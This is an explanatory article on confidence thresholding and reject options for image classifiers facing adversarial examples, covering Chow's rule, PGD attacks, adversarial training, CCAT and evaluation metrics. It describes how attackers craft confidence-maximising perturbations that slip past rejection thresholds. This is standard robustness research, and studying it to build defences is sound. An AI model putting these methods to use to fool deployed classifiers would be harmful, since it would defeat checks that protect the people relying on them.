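# Confidence thresholding and rejection of adversarial inputs in classifiers

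## Confidence, rejection and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Most modern classifiers also output a score between 0 and 1, which users tend to read as the probability that the answer is right. Confidence thresholding means withholding the answer whenever that score falls below a set value. The idea dates back to the 1950s as a way of handling hard inputs. Since about 2017, researchers have also tried it, along with more elaborate rules for refusing to answer, against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, by an amount a viewer would hardly notice, to make the classifier err. Researchers still disagree about whether refusal works as a defence against such inputs.

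### From softmax to a threshold

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes first produces K real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function then turns the logits into something that looks like a set of probabilities:

$$f_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats the output $f_k(x)$ as the probability that x belongs to class k, because the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The network's answer is the class with the largest output, and its confidence is the value of that output, $\mathrm{conf}(x)=\max_k f_k(x)$. With ten classes, confidence cannot drop below 0.1, the value it takes when all the outputs are equal.

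However, the formula does not guarantee that the number is a true probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of about 0.67. Doubling all three leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the confidence to about 0.87, because confidence increases as the gaps between logits widen. Training encourages wide gaps in favour of the correct class on the training images, but does not directly limit the gaps on other inputs.

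A classifier with a reject option has one possible output besides its classes, "no answer", often written ⊥. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström et al., 2025) describes such a model as a predictor paired with a rejector. Its concrete example is the threshold rule, which returns the predicted class if conf(x) is at least τ and rejects the input otherwise. Raising τ should lower the error rate among accepted inputs but increase the number of rejections.

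C. K. Chow derived the optimal τ in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c. If the most likely class has true probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting is the best choice when p is at most 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states this rule, known as Chow's rule, for any number of classes and with a rejection loss that may vary from input to input. At c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above the threshold doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The largest of K probabilities is never below 1/K, so if c is greater than 1 − 1/K, the best policy is never to reject.

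Chow's rule is optimal when the true class probabilities are known, but in practice they never are. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), later theory requires a system that can rank inputs by how likely it is to classify them correctly. Softmax confidence is the usual proxy for this likelihood in deep networks, and it works fairly well on ordinary data. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with a method for choosing the threshold τ so that, with high probability, the error rate on accepted inputs stays below a level the user chooses. This guarantee holds for inputs from the same source as those used to set τ, so it does not cover an attacker's inputs, which come from a different source.

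### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy and colleagues described such examples for image classifiers in 2013, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a single unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs. An attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. The sum then grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight, so small changes can add up to a large shift when n is large. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. With ε at 0.03, the sum grows by more than 90 times m. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow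 and colleagues argued that designers keep them close enough to linear, to make training easier, that the same attack works.

"Slightly" needs a definition, and the usual one is a cap on the length of the perturbation δ in some norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

L2 (p = 2) is Euclidean length. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. L∞, the limit as p grows, is the largest change to any single value, and L0, by convention, is the number of values or pixels that changed. The cap is called the perturbation budget, ε.

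Digital images commonly store each colour value as an 8-bit integer from 0 to 255, so a change of 1 becomes 1/255 when the values are rescaled to the range 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 8 on the original scale. *Auto-ART* (2026) takes this budget from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it as the default in its tests.

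The norms allow quite different attacks. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74 and an L1 length of about 96. Turning one black pixel white gives almost the same L2 length, 1.73, but an L1 length of only 3 and an L∞ length of 1, about thirty times an L∞ budget of 8/255. Evaluations that use several norms therefore set a separate budget for each. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) introduced CCAT, a method that trains the network towards near-uniform output on perturbed inputs. They attacked CIFAR-10 models with budgets of 0.03 in L∞, 2 in L2, 24 in L1 and 10 in L0. None of these norms perfectly measures what people can see, as Carlini and Wagner concede, but the field uses them because they are precise.

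### Finding the perturbation, and training against it

The attacker wants the δ within budget that does the most damage, and the gradient shows which way to go. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is large when a network with weights θ gives the true class y a low probability on input x. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient of L with respect to the image, then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

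$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker may restart it many times and keep the best result.

The loss surface has many local peaks, so PGD could get stuck on a poor one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This evidence concerns ordinary classifiers and the ordinary loss, and it does not automatically carry over to a model that can reject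 inputs, because the attacker then has a different goal.

Mądry and colleagues built their defence on the same search. Adversarial training looks for weights that minimise the worst loss the attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In practice, training alternates between the two halves. For each batch of images, PGD finds an approximately worst δ (the inner maximum), and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights on the perturbed images with their true labels as targets (the outer minimum). The strength of the inner attack matters a good deal, because networks trained against the one-step method at larger budgets learned to handle its narrow range of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes ended up predicting the same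 class for every input.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Ordinary training of the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images. These 2017 results have since been improved on, though perhaps less than progress elsewhere in machine learning would suggest. *Auto-ART* tested ten RobustBench models and found accuracies under attack from 43.21% to 70.69%. *VanillaBench* (2026), which tested a different selection of models, reports 82–94% accuracy on clean images and 27–64% under AutoAttack, a set of several attacks that many now regard as the most reliable test. It also finds that the models are still substantially less accurate on clean images than undefended models of the same architecture. Even the best of these models misclassifies roughly three in ten images under attack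 at the standard budget, which is a large part of the appeal of letting a model reject inputs.

### Why ordinary confidence is a poor guard

Thresholding works on natural inputs because the ones a network misclassifies often lie near the boundary between two classes, where the top two probabilities are close. A threshold would also catch adversarial examples just over the boundary, but an attacker has no reason to stop there. The attacker can keep following the gradient past the boundary, and each further step widens the gap between the wrong class's logit and the rest.

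Early experiments produced high-confidence errors even with attacks that were not designed to. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a single gradient-sign step at ε = 0.25. The network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images, the error rate was 87.15% and the average probability assigned to the wrong labels was 96.6%. Adversarial training cut the MNIST error rate to 17.9%, but average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

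Standard PGD lowers the probability of the true class. An attacker who knows about the threshold can do better by using the same gradient steps to raise the probability of a wrong class. Stutz and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on normally trained networks, with τ set to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the network classified correctly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks found an accepted, misclassified version of every image that could pass the threshold at all. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they did so for 99.9% of such images.

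An attacker can start from random noise instead of a real image. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) reports that adversarial noise, which is random noise tuned to raise confidence, fooled a plain CIFAR-10 network completely. Raising τ does not solve these problems, because a threshold high enough to reject errors made with 97% confidence or more would also reject many clean images that the network classifies correctly.

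### Two ways of counting errors

Classifiers that must always answer are usually evaluated by robust error, the share of test inputs for which some perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification. A detector, meaning a classifier that may also reject inputs, needs a metric that accounts for rejections. Two such metrics are in use, and the same model can score very differently on them.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses what may be called robust error with detection. Write g for the detector, so that g(x) is either a class or ⊥. Then

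$$R_{\text{det}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{\,g(x)\ne y\ \text{ or }\ g(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\,\}\Big]$$

where **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if not. An input counts as an error if the detector misclassifies or rejects it when clean, or if some perturbation turns it into an accepted wrong answer. Rejecting a clean image costs as much as getting it wrong, and rejecting a perturbed one costs nothing. (A cost that depends on the size of the perturbation would lie between those extremes.)

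Stutz and colleagues use a confidence-thresholded robust error. With h(x) for the class the network would predict before any rejection, it is

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ \mathrm{conf}(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\mathbf{1}\{h(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n\}}{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{conf}(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\}}$$

The numerator counts the inputs that have at least one perturbation the classifier accepts and misclassifies, and the denominator counts the inputs that have at least one perturbation it accepts. Both counts include the unchanged input as a perturbation. At τ = 0 the classifier accepts every input, so the formula reduces to standard robust error.

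Suppose a detector is given 100 clean images. It accepts 90 and classifies them correctly, accepts 4 and misclassifies them, and rejects 6 that it would have classified correctly. An attacker then turns 45 of the 90 and 3 of the 6 into accepted errors. The other 3 rejected images stay rejected whatever the attacker does.

| Images | Number | Errors in robust error with detection | Numerator of RErr(τ) | Denominator of RErr(τ) |
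|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right, attack succeeds | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Accepted and right, attack fails | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Accepted and wrong | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rejected though right, attack succeeds | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rejected though right, attack fails | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 52 | 97 |

Robust error with detection is 55/100, or 55%, and the confidence-thresholded figure is 52/97, or about 53.6%. The two differ only in how they treat the 3 images that never pass the threshold. Tramèr's measure counts them as errors, while the measure of Stutz and colleagues excludes them from both the errors and the total. Both measures count the 3 rejected images that the attacker pushes over the threshold as errors.

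The gap between robust error with detection and confidence-thresholded error can be much larger than a point and a half. Suppose a detector accepts only one image out of 100, and the classifier labels that image correctly under every perturbation. The robust error with detection is 99%, but the confidence-thresholded error is zero. Confidence-thresholded error therefore means little without the clean rejection rate, the share of correctly classified, unperturbed inputs that the model rejects. Stutz and colleagues hold that rate to 1% for this reason. In the earlier 100-image example it is 6 out of 96, or 6.25%, so their protocol would require a lower τ. Papers on detectors also often report a bypass rate, the share of adversarial examples that both fool the classifier and get past the detector. This rate excludes mistakes on clean images.

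All of these formulas involve the worst perturbation within the budget, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. Evaluators use the strongest attack they have instead, and a weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner showed this early on with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of another. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks succeeded every time. This is why researchers call for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence, including its rejection rule.

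Stutz and colleagues think a network can be trained to give low confidence on perturbed inputs, so that a threshold rejects them even when the type of attack was not included in training. Others would go beyond a single confidence score by adding a second output head or checking whether several models agree. *Learning to Verify* (2026) starts from this line of work. Tramèr doubts that either approach to rejection can gain very much, because he proves that any detector robust at distance ε can be turned into an equally robust classifier at ε/2, although that classifier is too slow to be practical.

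## The case for training low confidence on perturbed inputs

Mądry and colleagues trained their network to classify perturbed images correctly, using an objective with no threshold. In *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) found that a network trained this way tends to be less confident when it errs, so a threshold can catch some of the errors. Two years later, Stutz and colleagues made low confidence on perturbed images the aim of training rather than a side effect. Their method, CCAT, largely gives up on classifying these images and relies on a threshold to reject them.

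### What adversarial training does to confidence

Wu and colleagues started from the common assumption that natural images of one class lie on or near a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and that the surfaces of different classes are separate. A good model would be confident only near these surfaces. An attacker who can make only small changes to a picture of a cat could then move it off the cat surface, but not to a point that the model confidently labels a truck.

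They turned this into a property that one can test. Pick a confidence level p and a budget ε. A model has good separation if the following probability, taken over the data, is small:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \text{ and some } k\ne y \text{ have } f_k(x+\delta)\ge p\big]$$

This is the share of inputs for which an attacker can make the model give a wrong answer with confidence p or more. Mistakes made with confidence below p do not count.

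Adversarial training pushes this share down, and the proof takes only a few lines. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is −log f_y(x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. Suppose a perturbation gives some wrong class a probability of at least p. The outputs sum to 1, so the true class has at most 1 − p, and the loss there is at least −log(1 − p). Now let $\bar L$ be the average, over the data, of the worst loss within the budget, which is the quantity that adversarial training minimises. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean m can reach a value a at most m/a of the time. Hence

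$$\text{share of inputs with a wrong answer at confidence } p \;\le\; \frac{\bar L}{-\log(1-p)}$$

When $\bar L = 0.5$, a fairly mediocre result, the bound is 72% at p = 0.5, 22% at p = 0.9 and 11% at p = 0.99. Training that only half succeeds therefore still rules out most of the very confident mistakes, but it guarantees little about the unconfident ones. Wu and colleagues also proved that the weak bound at p = 0.5, which covers all mistakes, cannot be improved without further assumptions. The bound can become small at high p because cross-entropy grows without limit as the true class's probability goes to zero. Squared error has a maximum, so the bound it gives never drops below $\bar L$.

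The bound assumes the exact worst perturbation and the true average over all data, but training only approximates both. So Wu and colleagues measured the separation of the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained. For each of 300 test images, they searched within an L∞ distance of about 0.03 for a version that the network misclassified with confidence of at least 0.9. They found one for 26 images, compared with 277 for an ordinarily trained version of the same network.

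They then tried a confidence threshold. For each of 1,000 images that the network classified correctly, they ran an attack targeting each wrong class in turn and kept the most confident wrong answer.

| L∞ budget | Attack succeeds, no threshold | Attack succeeds, τ = 0.90 | Attack succeeds, τ = 0.99 | Clean rejection rate, τ = 0.90 | Clean rejection rate, τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 27.4% |
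| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 24.1% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 24.6% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 23.5% |

The clean rejection rate should not depend on the attacker's budget, so the small variation down each column is presumably because each row uses a fresh sample of images. On the ordinary network, a threshold of 0.99 had almost no effect. At the smallest budget, it lowered the attack's success rate from 99.3% to 98.9%.

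At a budget of 0.01 the threshold works well, although it rejects at least an eighth of the correct answers on clean images. At 0.03, the budget the network trained on, a threshold of 0.90 rejects a tenth of the correct answers and stops only 5 of the 34.7 percentage points of attacks. Confidence is still informative at this larger budget, but less so, even though the defender needs it more there.

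Wu and colleagues tried to repair suspicious inputs as well as reject them. Their method searches a small neighbourhood of the input for the point of highest confidence and returns the class found there. With the attack budget and search radius both 0.01, the attack changed the predicted class of 352 images. The search ranked the right class first for 94 of them and second for another 208. It also introduced 27 new errors among the 8,648 images where the attack had lowered confidence without changing the class. The method is some way from being a usable defence, but the results are further evidence that confidence helps indicate which answers to trust.

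*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) later reached the same view from an extensive study of robust models. These models were less overconfident than ordinary ones, and their confidence helped to reject wrong answers even on adversarial examples. However, the paper notes that they seem to overfit the attacks used in training.

Wu and colleagues suggested two reasons why the signal fades near 0.03. Gradient steps may explore only a small part of so large a region, so training fixes the confidence only in that part. The region may also be too large to require confident, correct answers throughout. Changing every value of an image by 0.03 can produce something close to random noise, and it makes little sense to require a confident "cat" for that. They proposed asking for confident, correct answers only within a small trusted region, of perhaps 0.01, and for low confidence outside it.

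### Earlier designs with a sliding target

Others had already tried training targets other than the true label. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) adds an extra class, called NULL, to the network's outputs. The larger an adversarial example's perturbation, the more probability its training target moves from the true class to NULL. The amount depends on how the perturbation's size ranks among those of all the adversarial examples generated for training. If 60% of them have a smaller perturbation, the target assigns 0.6 to NULL and multiplies the true class's original probability by 0.4.

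Other work concerned inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, describes adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which searches around atypical inputs for the point where the network is most confident and trains the network to be less confident there.

CCAT uses a training target that changes with the size of the perturbation, as NULL labelling does, and lowers confidence at the point where an attack finds it highest, as ACET does. It needs no extra class, because softmax can already express uncertainty by giving every class the same probability. Stutz and colleagues mainly added an argument about what happens beyond the perturbation budget used in training.

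### Why a uniform output extends and a confident one does not

Adversarial training constrains the network's behaviour only inside the perturbation budget. An attacker can go outside it by using a larger budget or measuring it in a different norm. Stutz and colleagues observed that adversarial examples often lie just beyond the region that the network trained on.

Suppose the network extrapolates its trained behaviour, predicting "cat" with high confidence in all directions from each picture of a cat, and "truck" likewise from each picture of a truck. These regions must meet somewhere between the pictures, and there a tiny step changes a confident "cat" into a confident "truck". High confidence therefore cannot extend over the whole input space without such abrupt changes. A uniform output avoids them because it is the same whether it is extended from a cat or a truck.

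Stutz and colleagues illustrated this with MNIST digits. They blended an image x of a 2 into an image x′ of a 7 using (1 − κ)x + κx′, with κ increasing from 0 to 1. An adversarially trained network stayed highly confident throughout, even on blends that resemble no digit, and switched classes abruptly. The CCAT network's output became nearly uniform soon after the blend moved away from the 2, and its confidence rose again only close to the 7.

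This argument is about what networks can easily extrapolate, and it is not a proof. A network with a uniform output at distance ε could still have a different output at 2ε, although the training does not push it to. In experiments, whether real networks kept the uniform output varied between datasets.

### CCAT step by step

CCAT changes both the attack and the target used in ordinary adversarial training. It leaves half of each batch of images unchanged and trains the network on that half with the true labels, so that the network keeps classifying clean images confidently and correctly.

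For each image in the second half, the algorithm looks for the perturbation that makes the network most confident in any wrong class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{k\ne y}\; f_k(x+\delta)$$

Standard PGD only lowers the probability of the true class, which is too easy a goal here. With ten classes, it would succeed by producing an output of 0.02 for the true class and about 0.11 for each of the others, but any sensible threshold would reject that output. The search takes 40 steps. If a step doesn't raise the objective, the search discards it and shortens the next one. It starts either at the clean image or at a random distance from it in a random direction, so it doesn't always start near the edge of the perturbation budget.

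The perturbed image then needs a target. CCAT mixes the true label with the uniform distribution:

$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,\text{one-hot}(y)+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here one-hot(y) is the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. As the perturbation grows from zero to the full budget, λ falls from 1 to 0 and the target moves from the true label to the uniform distribution. The exponent ρ sets how fast this happens, and Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10, which makes the change very fast. With K = 10 classes, the targets are as follows.

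| Size of perturbation, as a share of the budget | λ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 6.7% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With ρ = 1, the true class would still have a target probability of 0.55 halfway to the edge of the perturbation budget. With ρ = 10, that probability falls to 0.55 about a fifteenth of the way to the edge, and the target distribution is practically uniform over the outer half of the budget. The drop is deliberately steep so that the network's output is already constant as it approaches the edge, since a constant output is the easiest to continue beyond it.

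The training step lowers the cross-entropy between the network's output and this mixed target, which is smallest when the two are equal. Label smoothing, common in ordinary training, also mixes the true label with a uniform distribution, but it uses the same proportions for every image. In CCAT, the proportions depend on how far the attack moved the image.

Stutz and colleagues chose the threshold τ after training. They set aside 1,000 test images, sorted the network's confidence on the ones it classified correctly, and placed τ so that at most 1% of those fell below it. They didn't use adversarial examples to choose it. For CCAT, τ was about 0.6 on SVHN and 0.85 on MNIST. According to the table, a network that matched its targets exactly on SVHN would reject an image once the attack had moved it by about 6% of the budget, which is less than half a step on the 8-bit scale. Whether such sensitivity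 is desirable depends on how much harm rejections cause.

The results were not very sensitive to ρ. On CIFAR-10, the confidence-thresholded robust error under the confidence-maximising attack fell from 72.4% at ρ = 1 to 63.0% at ρ = 10, and was the same at ρ = 12. On SVHN, it fluctuated between 32.8% and 44.2% and was lowest at ρ = 6. Stutz and colleagues kept ρ = 10 because it did better against attacks not used in training.

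### A two-point problem

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat. Stutz and colleagues proposed an explanation, along with a small theorem. If the perturbation budget is large enough, the region around one training image may contain images of another class, and adversarial training then requires contradictory confident predictions.

The example puts all the data at two points on a line, 0 and ε, so the distance between them equals the budget. The point 0 always belongs to class 2, and ε always belongs to class 1. A share $p_0$ of the data lies at 0. Without an attacker, a classifier can easily get both points right.

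Adversarial training minimises

$$p_0\max\{-\log f_2(0),\,-\log f_2(\varepsilon)\}+(1-p_0)\max\{-\log f_1(0),\,-\log f_1(\varepsilon)\}$$

because the attacker can move either point onto the other. The best solution gives the same output at both points, with probability $p_0$ for class 2. Let $p_0$ be 0.7. The network then answers "class 2" everywhere, with confidence 0.7, and errs on the 30% of the data at ε. In general the error is the smaller of $p_0$ and $1-p_0$. Mixing in clean examples, half and half, leaves the solution where it was.

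Under CCAT the attack still moves each point onto the other, but the distance is the full budget, so λ is 0 and the target is half and half. Consider what the network then sees at the point 0. Clean data with a weight of 0.7 calls for class 2, and attacked data from the other point, with a weight of 0.3, calls for 0.5 on each class. The best output for class 2 is therefore 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. At the point ε, by the same sum, the best output for class 1 is 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. Both answers are right. The clean labels always tip the balance, because the attacked data no longer argues for the other side. The general condition for zero error is

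$$\lambda(\varepsilon)<\min\Big\{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\,\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\Big\}$$

which the formula for λ always satisfies, since it gives λ(ε) = 0.

The zero in the theorem is the error on clean data, and the CCAT solution is not robust on these two points, although Stutz and colleagues present this as a case where CCAT achieves accuracy and robustness together. Each point is a permitted perturbation of the other, so an attacker can fool any classifier that accepts both and labels both correctly. The CCAT solution has a robust error of 100% if the threshold is below 0.65, and it rejects every clean input at ε if the threshold is between 0.65 and 0.85. The constant answer from adversarial training has a robust error of 30%, the lowest that any classifier can reach on this problem. The theorem does establish the narrower but still useful result that conflicting targets can reduce the accuracy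 of adversarial training somewhat, and that CCAT removes the conflict. It is less clear how much of the lost accuracy on real images this conflict accounts for, because two photographs of different things will rarely agree to within 0.03 in every colour value.

### The original results

The 2020 experiments used small networks, and their results are now dated. All the networks below could reject inputs, each with a confidence threshold set by the same 1% rule. For each image, Stutz and colleagues counted the worst result over several attacks, up to seven for each norm, most of them rewritten to maximise confidence. CCAT and standard adversarial training both used only L∞ perturbations of up to 0.03 during training, with half of each batch left clean. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images.

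| Attack and budget | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT | CIFAR-10, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.7% | 13.2% |
| L∞, 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% | 43.5% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 81.0% |
| L2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% | 70.9% |
| L1, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% | 96.9% |
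| L0, 10 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% | 36.9% |
| Border of 3 pixels, any change | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Distal examples (share accepted) | 86.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 76.2% |

The SVHN results fit the extrapolation argument. Adversarial training fails almost completely against L2 and L1 attacks, which were not used in training, while CCAT's error is lower on these attacks than on the one used to train it. The L2 budget of 2 also allows larger perturbations than any used to train CCAT, since changing every value by the full 0.03 gives an L2 length of about 1.66. Even so, the network's output stayed flat enough for the threshold to reject most of the perturbed inputs.

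Distal examples are random noise that the attacker has tuned to raise confidence. CCAT rejected all of them on every dataset, whereas the adversarially trained networks accepted most. This is the clearest support for the idea that low confidence extends to inputs far from the data.

The CIFAR-10 results support the argument less well. On the L∞ attack that both methods trained against, CCAT did worse than plain adversarial training and much worse than TRADES, though the TRADES network had about 46 million weights and CCAT's had 4 million. The comparison with plain adversarial training is fairer, but the gap of about six points understates the difference, because confidence-thresholded error also includes mistakes on clean images, and CCAT makes far fewer of those. Among images that each network classified correctly when clean, the attack succeeded against CCAT on 59.9% and against adversarial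 training on 47.6%.

Extrapolating from an L∞ budget of 0.03 to 0.06 is the most direct test of the hypothesis, and the hypothesis mostly fails it on CIFAR-10, where CCAT's error at 0.06 was 92.4%, about the same as that of adversarial training. If an attacker can choose among all the unfamiliar attacks, CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 is 94.8%. Without the larger L∞ attack, it is 77.6%, while every other method compared is above 93%. On SVHN, with all the attacks included, CCAT's error is 61.1%, against 99.9% for adversarial training.

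The MNIST results are closer to those on SVHN. At the L∞ budget of 0.3 used in training, CCAT had an error of 7.4%, compared with 1.7% for adversarial training. When the budget was raised to 0.4, CCAT's error rose to 11.9% and adversarial training's rose to 100%.

CCAT's clearest advantage is its accuracy on clean images. Its 6.7% error on CIFAR-10 is less than half that of adversarial training and slightly below the 7.4% of an ordinary network with the same threshold rule. CCAT also did better than adversarial training on images with natural damage such as blur and noise, with an average error of 8.5% compared with 16.2%. Part of this second advantage comes from rejecting images instead of classifying them, since CCAT rejected every image with certain kinds of noise.

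All of CCAT's protection comes from rejection. Without the threshold, its robust error under the confidence-maximising attack was 91.0% on SVHN and 95.0% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training had errors of 56.9% and 61.3% under the same attack, and adding a threshold lowered them by no more than two points. An attacker can change the class that CCAT predicts almost at will, but struggles to do so with high confidence. Fewer attacks succeed against an adversarially trained network, but most of those that do have enough confidence to pass the threshold. Raising the clean rejection rate from 1% to 5% made little difference to CCAT, lowering its error on the familiar attack from 39.1% to 36.5% on SVHN and from 68.4% to 66.0% on CIFAR-10.

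Not all of these results held up under stronger attacks. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) later ran such attacks on CIFAR-10, and CCAT came last of all the methods compared.

### An outside test

In *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) trained CCAT on MNIST, using a lightly modified version of the original code, to compare it with their own method. At every threshold from 0.2 upwards, CCAT rejected all images of random noise and at least 99% of the images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. A group of 16 ordinary networks that voted on each noise image reached 97% rejection only when the rule required 90% agreement. CCAT's rejection of the noise images agrees with what Stutz and colleagues found for distal examples, although the noise here was not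 tuned to raise the network's confidence.

Fentham and colleagues also ran PGD attacks from a standard software library. At each threshold above zero that they report, CCAT rejected every image attacked in L∞ and nearly every image attacked in L2, including weakly perturbed ones that it would often have classified correctly. This does not show that CCAT is a perfect defence, because these attacks were not designed to find confident errors. Stutz and colleagues had already found that, on MNIST with the threshold in place, CCAT's error was 0.2% under the standard PGD objective and 7.1% under the confidence-maximising one.

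More recent work has tended to keep the reject option and look for more evidence to base it on. *Learning to Verify* cites research on rejection and on unfamiliar attacks as a reason to combine several aspects of a model's behaviour, whereas CCAT relies on a single confidence estimate.

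## The case for better rejection signals than confidence

An attacker can raise a network's confidence in a wrong answer, so several groups concluded that rejection was sound but needed a better signal than confidence. Some trained a second output to detect the network's mistakes, some tested whether the answer stays the same under small changes to the image, and others gave the network an extra class that means "don't know".

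### The probability of the true class

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set out to reject wrong answers, whatever had caused them. Earlier detectors were mostly built to spot attacked images, which made sense for ordinary networks because they misclassify nearly all of them. An adversarially trained network, however, classifies more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so rejecting every attacked image would throw away many right answers.

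Their ideal score is the probability that the network gives to the true class, $t(x)=f_y(x)$, which they call true confidence. Computing it requires the label, so it is available on a labelled test set but not in deployment. They set each threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified inputs and measured accuracy on the remaining inputs. The attack was 10-step PGD.

| Network | CIFAR-10 images | No rejection | Threshold on confidence | Threshold on true confidence |
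|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 95.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained | Clean | 82.7% | 87.4% | 96.6% |
| Adversarially trained | Attacked | 53.6% | 57.2% | 88.8% |

The 100% for the ordinary network under attack is less impressive than it looks, because that network classifies only 0.22% of the attacked images correctly. A rule that accepts only right answers would therefore accept at most 22 images out of 10,000. The last row is more informative. If each threshold rejects exactly 5% of the right answers, confidence removes about 8 of the 46 percentage points of wrong answers, and true confidence removes about 40.

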